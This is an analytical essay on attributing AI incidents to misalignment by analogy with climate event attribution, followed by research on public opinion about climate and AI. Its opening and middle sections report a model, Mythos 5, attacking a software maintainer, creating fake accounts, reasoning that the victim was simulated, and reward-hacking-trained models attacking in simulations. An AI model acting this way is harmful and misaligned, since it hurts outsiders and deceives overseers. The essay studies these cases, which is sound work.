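Comparing a model with a retrained copy is closer to what climate scientists do. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with more alignment exercises. In one kind of exercise, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting this. The exercises reduced biased reasoning but did not eliminate it. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the retrained copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The experiment measured reasoning in simulated scenarios, so it does not show how many attacks the exercises would have prevented.

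Training also has an element of chance. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the company had seen between training runs before. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it, a choice it now regards as a mistake. The versions also differed in that only the released one was trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. To isolate the effect of one part of training, researchers would need several training runs with it and several without it. Rerunning a single retrained model 200 times would not be enough, because all 200 reruns would reflect the same chance effects from one training run.

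Researchers can also add a suspected cause instead of removing it. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in ways that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn rewards) attacked in 38% of runs (26–52%). This is good evidence that such training can lead to such an attack, which lawyers call general causation. It does not show specific causation, meaning that such training led to the real attack, because that depends on how OpenAI had trained its models.

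The third substitute is the same model with different instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues' "DO NOT ATTACK" section prevented most attacks without removing whatever had made the model willing to attack, so changing the instructions measures the value of a precaution. Similarly, calculating how many people would have survived the heat of 2021 if every home in Seattle had had air conditioning would be useful to the city, but it would not estimate the effect of climate change.

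Finally, investigators can ask what a careful human would have done with the same task and information. This helps them decide whether the model's conduct was a fault, much as a court asks what a reasonable person would have done. But the comparison works badly as a counterfactual. Anthropic's incidents involved sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in one of them. Most people would have given up long before they could do any damage, so the comparison would mix the effects of human caution and fatigue. Investigators also can't put the same person through the same session 200 times with no memory of previous attempts.

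Researchers could best approximate the effect of a tendency by comparing several retrained versions of the model, provided they measure the tendency in each version and check that the versions are equally capable. Even then, they would be estimating the effect of replacing one kind of training with another, so they would need to specify the replacement to give "the same world without misalignment" a single meaning.

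### A worked example

Suppose an agent attacks an outsider during a test whose task turns out to be impossible. Investigators rerun the test 200 times from the beginning, and the agent attacks in 20 runs. They run a comparison model 200 times, and it attacks in 4. The probability ratio is 10%/2%, or 5, and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 0.8.

The usual approximation for the 95% interval works with the logarithm of the ratio:

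ln 5 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/200 + 1/4 − 1/200)

This gives a ratio between about 1.7 and 14, and a FAR between 0.43 and 0.93. Most of the uncertainty comes from the count of 4, because a few more or fewer attacks would change the ratio considerably. After 400 runs, the investigators still can't be confident that the ratio exceeds 2, the threshold for civil cases. Unlike someone studying a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave, they can collect more data. If the rates stayed the same over 1,000 runs of each model, the interval would shrink to between 3.1 and 8.0.

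Next, the investigators make the task solvable and run the original model another 200 times. It attacks in 2 runs, so the ratio for the faulty task is 10 and its FAR is 0.9. The model accounts for 80% of the risk and the task for 90%, a total of 170%.

If neither change would cause new attacks, we would expect 16 of the 20 original attacks to disappear with the comparison model and 18 with the solvable task. These numbers add up to 34, which is more than 20 because at least 14 attacks must be in both groups. Those attacks needed both the original model and the impossible task. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, quote a definition of synergism as the existence of cases in which "both risk factors are needed for the effect".

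Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that among people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, the fractions of lung cancer attributable to each add up to more than one. They suggest counting the cases that needed both causes separately. For this, the investigators need a fourth experiment, with the comparison model and the solvable task. If it also produces 2 attacks in 200 runs, the original 20 divide as follows:

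| What the attack needed | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the original model and the impossible task | 16 | 80% |
| Only the impossible task | 2 | 10% |
| Only the original model | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 2 | 10% |

These shares add up to 100%. How to divide the blame for the 16 attacks between the model's developer and the test's designer is a legal question, not a scientific one, as Greenland and Robins say of asbestos and smoking. Each side could truthfully say that most of the attacks would not have happened without the other's mistake. In 1988, courts usually made whoever was responsible for the asbestos pay the full compensation, even to smokers.

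The July incidents probably had joint causes of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both an operational security failure and two alignment problems. AISI also investigated how alignment failures had "contributed to" its incident, while maintaining that a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves.

The shares also depend on the test, not just on the model. Greenland and Robins give the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which causes severe mental disability only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little of it, the fraction of disability attributable to the gene is close to zero. Similarly, a FAR of 0.8 in a test with an impossible task may not carry over to a test with a solvable one. The two models in the example behave identically when the task is solvable, so the FAR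 for the model falls to zero.

### Attacks that would have come later anyway

The FAR also doesn't measure whether an exposure made events happen sooner. In another of Greenland and Robins' examples, 24 of the soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test develop leukaemia over the next 20 years, compared with 18 expected without the exposure. The excess is 6 out of 24, so the FAR is 0.25. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the others. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, including six that would otherwise have occurred after the 20-year limit. The totals would be the same, but the radiation would have harmed all 24 soldiers.

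Reruns also have a limit, such as AISI's 50 turns. Suppose the original model attacks in the 5th turn and the comparison model in the 45th. Both count as attacks, so the calculation leaves out the effect of the original model's tendency on timing, even though 40 more turns might have given a monitor time to intervene. If a cause never delays or prevents attacks, the FAR is therefore the minimum share of attacks to which it contributed. Investigators can learn more by recording when each attack begins.

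### Explaining an incident by itself

Explaining an AI incident by misalignment can be circular. If the only evidence that a model is misaligned is that it attacked someone, saying that it attacked because it was misaligned adds no information. A student doctor in a play by Molière gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

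The explanation becomes informative when other evidence supports the tendency. Ideally, researchers would measure the tendency before the incident, in different situations, and use the measurements to predict which models will misbehave. Anthropic had some evidence of this kind, since its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described milder cases of both biased reasoning and recklessness. For instance, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic's tests before release did not show that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did.

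After the incidents, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning across its models, but the scores alone do not predict which models do harm. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the best scores, at about 1.7 and 1.6, and both were much less likely than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions in the simulated hacking challenge. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had slightly worse scores than Mythos 5, at 4.5 to 4.7 compared with about 4, yet they took harmful actions in only 22% and 39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Recklessness or greater ability may explain the rest of the difference in harm. The scenarios are also not fully independent of the incidents, because Anthropic designed them to bring out biased reasoning and based some of them on similar situations.

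Measuring a tendency independently is difficult even when there is no incident to explain. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says it is harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do. AISI tested whether three older Claude models would sabotage safety research and found no case of it. The models could not reliably tell the simulated workplace from real use, but when asked, they could still recognise the safety-related tasks as tests. AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence, as with the rain in Assam.

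Evidence from training can also avoid this circularity. If rewarding a model in training for giving up on impossible tasks reduced its attacks in unrelated tests, researchers would have identified a tendency by its cause as well as by the attacks. Anthropic's retrained copy of Mythos 5 is a step towards this, but the company has reported only the copy's reasoning scores.

### The lesson from ape language

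Summerfield and colleagues, writing at AISI a year before the incidents, warn against reading too much into strange behaviour. They compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

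Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research. Much of it relies on anecdotes and lacks control conditions. Many studies in effect judge models against perfect behaviour. That baseline is unsuitable because a system with some randomness will sometimes misbehave without any hidden aim. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls suggests cheating. In other studies, researchers invent a scenario that gives the model strong reasons to act unethically, then report that it did.

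Some of these objections do not apply to the July incidents, because nobody had designed AISI's test to provoke an attack on an outsider and the later reruns had control conditions. The objections apply more strongly to Anthropic's simulations. Anthropic acknowledges that the model running them tries to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

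Summerfield and colleagues also point out that a model given two conflicting instructions looks sinister if one is to shut itself down, but not if the choice is between two desserts. It would be worth following their suggestion and giving Mythos 5 a task it can complete only by breaking a trivial rule, such as a limit on answer length. If it broke trivial and serious rules equally often, the cause would more likely be a general weakness in following limits than a willingness to harm people.

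Terms such as "deception" also need care. Summerfield and colleagues reserve the word for cases in which the deceiver also knows the truth. Mythos 5's fake accounts meet this standard fairly easily, because the model created them itself, but its claim that the maintainer was simulated does not clearly meet it. Reading too much into a model's statements can also make the model look better than it is, as happened in July when Anthropic took Claude's statements about a simulation at face value.

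### Whether misalignment can be the cause

People who think reruns can attribute an incident to misalignment can reply that we often explain events by tendencies. If one glass breaks in the dishwasher and eleven similar ones survive, its fragility is part of the explanation, even if nobody knows what went wrong at the factory. Doctors also established that smoking causes lung cancer well before they understood how. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Opus 5 in the same set of scenarios, so the difference must come from the models. The weakness of this comparison is that the models differ in more than alignment, since Opus 5 also suspected more often that it was taking an alignment test.

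A more cautious view is that investigators should attribute incidents only to narrower causes, such as training data, rewards and instructions. Researchers can set these directly, as climate modellers set greenhouse gas levels. They can change misalignment only by changing something else, and its estimated effect may depend on what they change. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with obesity. Exercise, surgery and illness all make people thinner but affect health differently, so the number of deaths avoided by eliminating obesity depends on how people lose weight. Summerfield and colleagues accordingly recommend finding out whether a harmful behaviour comes from a model's initial training, its later fine-tuning or its prompts. Developers can also act on such findings.

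However, a tendency may have hundreds of small, interacting causes in training, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In such a case, the tendency may be the most useful cause to name. Similarly, we can reasonably say that heat killed someone, even though temperature is only a summary of how fast countless molecules are moving.

The most sceptical view is that once investigators have listed the training, the instructions, the internet access and the missing filters, the word "misalignment" adds nothing to the causal explanation. A company that wanted a harmless assistant and an army that wanted a ruthless hacker could build identical models, and both models could attack the same maintainer in the same way. Only the company's model would be misaligned, since the army got what it intended. But because the models are identical, on this view misalignment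 can't explain why the company's model attacked.

This argument is correct about the word "misalignment", but it does not show that the tendency had no effect. Whether a character in a computer program is a typing error also depends on what the programmer intended, yet correcting it can stop the program from crashing. "Misalignment caused the attack" is therefore defensible if it is short for a more specific claim, such as "the attack would probably not have happened if Mythos 5 had been less inclined to reason its way past evidence of harm". To test that, investigators need a separate measure of the inclination and a comparison model that differs in little else. For the attack on the maintainer, they have a partial measure but no comparison model.

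## Whether attribution changes what people believe

Investigators can establish what caused an event without convincing anyone outside their field. Many scientists and campaigners still hope that attribution studies will change minds, because people worry more easily about a flood in their own town than about a rise in the global average temperature. People who discuss this hope often confuse three things: living through extreme weather, believing that climate change caused it, and hearing from scientists that it did. A family that loses its house to a flood may not blame climate change, and many people who do blame it for floods have never heard of an attribution study.

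### Living through extreme weather

Some people do seem to change their minds after a disaster. Osaka and Bellamy, in *Natural Variability or Climate Change?*, cite research which found that Britons who had experienced flooding in the winter of 2013–14 considered climate change more pressing, and supported reducing emissions more, than other people did. But many other studies have found no such effect, or only a complicated one. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* quotes a review's conclusion that the relationship "still remains unclear" despite extensive research. Grossmann, in *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, summarises work by Peter Howe, who found that temperature shocks and disasters have limited and inconsistent effects on opinion, mostly on basic awareness. Sam Rowan of Concordia University studied governments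 instead, and found no sign that such events lead to climate policy reforms at any level, anywhere in the world.

The results vary partly because researchers define exposure differently, just as attribution results vary with how the event is defined. In Switzerland, researchers tried many definitions of exposure to two historic heatwaves. Depending on the definition, the same people over the same period seemed to become more supportive of climate policy, less supportive or neither. Most estimates were close to zero. People in the more exposed places did not perceive the weather as more extreme than other people did.

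The best evidence that experience matters comes from Texas, where a winter storm cut off many people's electricity in February 2021. *Disaster experience mitigates the partisan divide on climate change*, by Chen, Fariss and colleagues, uses two waves of surveys of Texans and treats the power cuts as a natural experiment. If the cuts hit people regardless of their politics, differences in opinion between those who lost power and those who didn't are probably due to the experience. The study found that personal experience of extreme weather narrowed the gap between the parties on climate beliefs and policies. Losing power in a winter storm is much harsher than a hot Swiss summer, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

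Any effect seems to fade. Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, cite evidence that events influence attitudes most when they are recent. They also matched 1,451 Americans to official weather records for their counties. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to live where an extreme event had occurred in the previous 30 days (48% compared with 43%), but Democrats reported experiencing more extreme weather. The comparison is not exact, because participants reported on 45 types of event over 120 days, while the records covered eight types over 30 days. But it suggests that politics affects what people notice, remember or count as extreme. A study that relies on self-reported experience may therefore find that experience changes people's opinions when their opinions have partly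 influenced what they reported.

### Believing that climate change was responsible

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this belief and draws on a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much climate change had increased the impact of floods, heatwaves, storms, wildfires, heavy rain and droughts in their country over recent decades. The average was 3.8, with heatwaves slightly higher and wildfires slightly lower. Participants also rated their support for five policies. 82% strongly supported protecting forests and land, but only 29% strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, and 22% strongly supported higher taxes on foods such as beef and dairy.

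People who blamed climate change more strongly for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. For five of the seven types of extreme weather, support was unrelated to the share of a country's population exposed. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain, but neither relationship remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for the countries' land area and general belief in climate change.

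Cologna and colleagues measured how each person interpreted the weather, but they measured exposure only for whole countries, averaged over decades, so their results do not establish that interpretation matters more than the weather itself. Almost everyone in the survey lived in a population that had been through heatwaves and heavy rain, which left little variation to analyse. They acknowledge that their data cannot show whether someone became more supportive after a flood in their own street. The survey also asked about decades of weather, so it did not measure whether people believed a finding about one particular event.

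The correlation has at least three possible explanations. Blaming climate change for a flood may lead people to support climate policy. Or people who already support climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change, a possibility Cologna and colleagues mention. A third factor, such as general worry about the environment, could cause both the blame and the support.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people worry about the environment. Of these, 90% blame climate change for extreme weather and 90% support a carbon tax. Among the other half, both figures are 30%. Within each half, people who blame climate change are no more likely to support the tax than people who don't. Yet in the whole group, 75% of those who blame climate change support it, compared with 37.5% of those who don't. Despite this gap of 37.5 percentage points, telling people about attribution studies would not increase support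 for the tax.

Researchers can adjust for politics, age and income, as Cologna and colleagues did, but not for every attitude that might affect both answers. Following the same people over several years would help show which belief changes first. An experiment in which researchers decide who hears about climate change would be even better.

People can be confident that climate change is responsible for an extreme event and still be wrong. Another group of researchers compared Americans' confidence in attributing five types of extreme event to climate change with scientific assessments, and found that people agreed with the assessments on only two types on average. Republicans were less confident on average that climate change was involved, although those who had been harmed more by extreme events were more confident. But Democrats agreed with the assessments less often than Republicans overall,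 perhaps because they confidently blamed climate change for types of event that scientists find hard to attribute.

### Motivated reasoning about causes

Many psychologists explain such differences by motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. People may be motivated by loyalty to a party or reluctance to see their way of life as harmful. AISI's researchers used the same term for Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated.

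Wyss and colleagues tested how politics affects attention to climate information. In August and September 2025, their participants made a series of choices between two options, usually one with a higher bonus and one with lower carbon emissions. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision, paying the participant the bonus, which was less than a dollar, and retiring emission permits so that the choice really affected emissions. Boxes on the screen hid the figures until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could measure how long each person looked at the bonus and how long at the emissions.

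Democrats spent relatively more time on the carbon figures than Republicans, but the difference was small: 0.08 on a scale from −1 (only money) to 1 (only carbon). Democrats' odds of choosing the lower-emission option were about twice as high, so if a Republican would have chosen it half the time, a similar Democrat would have chosen it about two-thirds of the time. Recent extreme weather in a participant's county did not detectably change the gap between the parties.

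Participants who blamed climate change more strongly for extreme weather looked at the carbon figures for longer and chose lower emissions more often, even after the researchers controlled for political party. But the parties differed most among those who blamed climate change most strongly. A Republican and a Democrat who agree about the cause of a heatwave may therefore still disagree about whether to give up money to reduce emissions.

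Wyss and colleagues consider their results consistent with motivated reasoning, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people who don't intend to act on a carbon figure have no reason to look at it. To detect motivated reasoning, researchers could show people an attribution study and randomly vary whether it finds an influence of climate change. If people rated the same method higher when they liked the result, their preferences would be affecting how they assess the evidence.

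People can also reason badly about causes without any such motive. According to *Attributions for extreme weather events*, people tend to prefer a single cause to several, and sufficient causes to ones that only change an event's probability. Attribution studies provide nearly the opposite. Climate change was almost certainly necessary for the Pacific Northwest heatwave, but far from sufficient. A reader who expects a sufficient cause may take "virtually impossible without climate change" to mean that climate change alone caused the heatwave, or may dismiss the finding because heatwaves also happened in the past.

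### Telling people what scientists found

In the autumn of 2023, researchers at Yale tested whether Americans would believe an attribution finding about the heatwave they had lived through that July (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024, *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves*). They randomly divided 3,902 adults into eight groups. One group read about cheetahs, and another read a short description of the heatwave. The other six read the same description with a finding added, such as that climate change had made the high temperatures at least 5 times more likely. Some versions expressed this as 400% more likely, or as a change from once every five years to at least once a year. Others explained how climate change makes heatwaves worse or how scientists compare climate models with and without emissions.

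Before reading anything, 53% believed that climate change had made the heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. The message with the percentage was the most effective, raising this share by 6 percentage points compared with the text about cheetahs. Explaining the science made little difference.

The team then ran a larger experiment with 10,813 people in India, Britain and the United States, reported in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026). They told some participants that climate change had made heatwaves, or floods, at least 3 times (or 200%) more likely in 2023. The next table compares the two experiments.

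| | United States, 2023 | Three countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the message | One heatwave | Heatwaves or floods in general |
| Already believed climate change made it much more likely | 53% | 65% (India 82%, Britain 59%, US 55%) |
| Largest increase | 6 points | 6.1 points |
| Percentages or multiples | Percentages slightly better | No difference |
| Support for government action | Slightly higher after two of six messages | Slightly higher after heatwave messages, mainly in Britain |

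Part of the increase came from reading about extreme weather at all. In the three-country experiment, a text that did not mention climate change raised belief by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with up to 0.14 for the texts with a finding, so the finding accounted for a little over half of the largest effect. Thomas-Walters and colleagues suggest that reading about the American heatwave may have reminded people of news reports that had already linked it to climate change.

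The messages had much less effect on what people wanted governments to do. In the three-country experiment, the heatwave messages raised support for government action by 0.03 standard deviations, and the flood messages had no significant effect. In the American experiment, the once-every-five-years message had the largest effect on such support, at 0.07. This could be luck, because the researchers compared six messages on at least seven outcomes, and about two of those 42 comparisons would seem significant by chance even if no message had worked.

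Beliefs about causes may still affect support for policy, even though these results are weak. A single sentence changes such a belief too little to have a large effect on anything that follows from it. Suppose that strengthening the belief by one standard deviation raised support by 0.2 standard deviations. A message that strengthened the belief by 0.14 standard deviations would then raise support by only 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.03, which is what the researchers found for heatwaves.

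Both experiments also measured whether the messages persuaded readers, not whether readers understood them. The evidence that climate change tripled the likelihood of an event is much weaker for floods in general than for heatwaves, yet the flood messages were about as persuasive. Reading about either type of event also strengthened people's beliefs about the other, which Thomas-Walters and colleagues call a spillover. This suggests that many readers took away a general impression that climate change makes the weather worse, which would have been the wrong lesson from the study of the rain in Assam.

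Participants answered the questions right after reading the message, so the experiments do not show whether anyone still believed the finding a month later. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to hear. On the other hand, the researchers had asked the same questions before the message, and people may dislike contradicting an answer they have just given. The message was also worded neutrally, and a more forceful one might have had a larger effect.

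Researchers have since begun to test the effects of attributing events before they happen. *How regional predictions of heat events in the coming summer* (2025) registers an experiment on whether linking predicted heat to climate change affects support for policies, and on whether people blame particular generations.

### Backfire and loss of trust

An attribution message could make sceptics more sceptical. In an earlier experiment, 1,504 Americans read news articles about hurricanes, wildfires or blizzards. When the article emphasised climate change, sceptics resisted it, and those who resisted also considered the hazard less severe. A presenter to the National Academies also warned of backlash.

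Thomas-Walters and colleagues looked for this backfire effect among the Americans most dismissive of climate change. Some messages had no significant effect on this group, but no message reduced their belief. The study also found no consistent differences between the parties, and the three-country experiment found no backfire either. The earlier result may differ because it came from an article that kept returning to climate change, which gives a sceptic more to object to than one neutral sentence does. Blizzards may also be a harder case, because many people find it strange to blame warming for snow. Backfire therefore seems possible but not typical.

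In a recent set of experiments on several topics, when researchers mentioned the uncertainty of evidence, people whose beliefs matched the evidence trusted it less and people whose beliefs conflicted with it trusted it more. There was no sign that this increased polarisation between the two groups. If the same applies to attribution studies, a team that publishes its wide uncertainty ranges may lose some trust among supporters and gain some among sceptics.

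*What's Up with the Weather?* (Ettinger, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explored these reactions in British focus groups. According to The World (2021), the groups had no more than four members so that everyone could explain their views fully. Participants liked how attribution connected climate change with weather they remembered, but struggled with some of the mathematics. They also found larger numbers more striking, such as 17 times more likely rather than 4 times. Very large probability ratios therefore call for caution, because they are often highly uncertain.

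### When studies disagree

Most experiments show people a single clear finding, but in real life they may come across several that seem to conflict. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers published 11 prominent attribution studies of the California drought. Five found a human influence, four found little or none, and two were uncertain. Some assessed whether the drought had become more likely and others whether it had become more severe, the same difference that confused readers after the Russian heatwave.

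Osaka and Bellamy interviewed 25 people about the drought, mostly scientists, journalists and water officials, and held focus groups with 20 farmers and environmentalists. They showed the groups news articles about studies with different conclusions. The farmers concentrated on an article attributing the drought to nature, and the environmentalists on one reporting that climate change had made it worse. One farmer complained, "There's a different study about everything." Another was so surprised to see a government agency blame natural causes that he questioned climate change as a whole.

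The environmentalists questioned even the study they preferred. Several said that scientists had not yet proved the link, but that this hardly mattered to them. One said of an article that found no human influence, "Even if this were true, it doesn't make any difference to me," and added that she would keep saving water.

Osaka and Bellamy had so few participants, and no control group, that they cannot show how common such reactions are or that reading the articles caused them. But their results suggest a limit to the Yale experiments, because readers given three articles, rather than a single sentence beginning "Scientists say", can pick the one they already agree with.

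The interviews also showed that some people whose work depends on the weather had never accepted the method. A local water official insisted that no real climate scientist would attribute a single event to climate change, although Stott, Stone and Allen had done so at least 14 years earlier. Officials who knew about the studies mostly thought them irrelevant to their decisions, because they were already planning for worse droughts.

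### Persuading people and reaching them

Attribution could persuade people by replacing a distant threat with something local and recent, and the experiments give this idea some support. In the three-country study, one of the heatwave messages moved people with weak prior beliefs by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those with strong ones. People who rarely heard about extreme weather in the media also responded more to the heatwave messages. So attribution findings can persuade people who are not already convinced. Those who are already convinced have little room left to move, which is probably why most of the messages had no significant effect in India.

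But the researchers had recruited their participants and shown them the text. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read, and those who need the information most may be the least likely to look for it. When Thomas-Walters and colleagues offered participants a link to World Weather Attribution's website, only 3.2% clicked on it, and none of the messages increased that share. Wyss and colleagues' result also suggests that people who care less about emissions will pay less attention to information about them, even when they only have to move the mouse to see it.

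Critics may therefore be right that attribution mostly reaches people who are already convinced, but they may underestimate its effect on the people it reaches. Weather forecasts and local news may reach others better than attribution groups' websites, because people look at them for other reasons. Even then, a single report is unlikely to have much effect. *Communicating links between extreme weather events and climate change* (Ettinger, 2026) still describes the evidence on such "teachable moments" as mixed.

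### Public opinion and AI incidents

People learn about most AI incidents only from the news. ChatGPT's users could see its flattery for themselves in April 2025, but hardly anyone witnessed the attacks of July 2026. Public beliefs about the cause of those attacks therefore depend heavily on what companies, investigators and journalists report.

Americans were already uneasy about AI before those attacks. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports an early 2026 poll in which six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% among adults surveyed in February. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found more concern than excitement about AI, and little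 trust in it. In early May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast.

The figure was already 71% two months before anyone had heard of the July incidents, eight points higher than in Pew's February survey. If a pollster had found 71% in August instead, many people would have credited the incidents with the increase. The two surveys used different questions, samples and answer options. In Pew's survey, 16% said they were not sure. Among those who gave a definite opinion, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 63/84, or 75%. Leaving out the "not sure" option could thus change the result by more than most news events do.

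Even if the same pollster asked the same question before and after an incident, a change in the answers would not show that the incident caused it. With samples of 1,000 people, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about four points between two polls. Other things also change between polls. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and people's views of AI may depend more on their own experience of it, or on worries about their jobs, than on an attack on a software project. A poll showing that the public is worried after an incident also doesn't show that people blame misalignment for it.

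Researchers who study disasters partly solve this problem by comparing Americans who answered a survey in the four weeks after a local disaster with people who answered in the four weeks before one, if possible in the same county. This works less well for AI incidents, because the news reaches the whole country at once and leaves no unaffected county to compare with. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also published their reports within two weeks of one another, so even a sudden change in opinion at that time could not be attributed to any one report.

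An experiment like the Yale team's would be more informative. Researchers could give everyone the same short account of the attack on the maintainer. They could also tell some people that Mythos 5 kept attacking in reruns despite evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and tell others that a clear prohibition usually stopped it. Both findings are true, but the first makes the model look worse and the second draws attention to a precaution that the testers left out. The researchers could then ask how much people blamed the model, its developer and the testers, and repeat the questions a month later. With about 1,100 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a six-point difference, roughly the size of the effect in the climate experiments.

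The California drought suggests that people who read both findings might focus on the one that fits what they already believe. Those who distrust AI companies could focus on the continued attacks, and those who think the danger is exaggerated could focus on the missing prohibition. Anthropic gave readers a similar choice when it changed its explanation of its own incidents between July and September. It was right to correct the explanation, but people who read the first version may never have learned of the second. Those who read both could treat the change as evidence of honesty or as a reason to trust neither.

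Opinion on AI is much less partisan than opinion on the climate. In YouGov's poll from the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. Gallup found a gap between the parties of 13 points in 2001 and 53 points in 2021 on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but Americans probably have less reason at present to judge an AI incident by what their party thinks. The partisan gap on AI could still widen within 20 years, as the gap on the climate did.

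Officials can act without waiting for public opinion. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has issued subpoenas over AI safety incidents. These demands for evidence could produce some of the records that outside investigators have lacked, but they do not show that the agency has decided what caused an incident or that voters had asked it to act.
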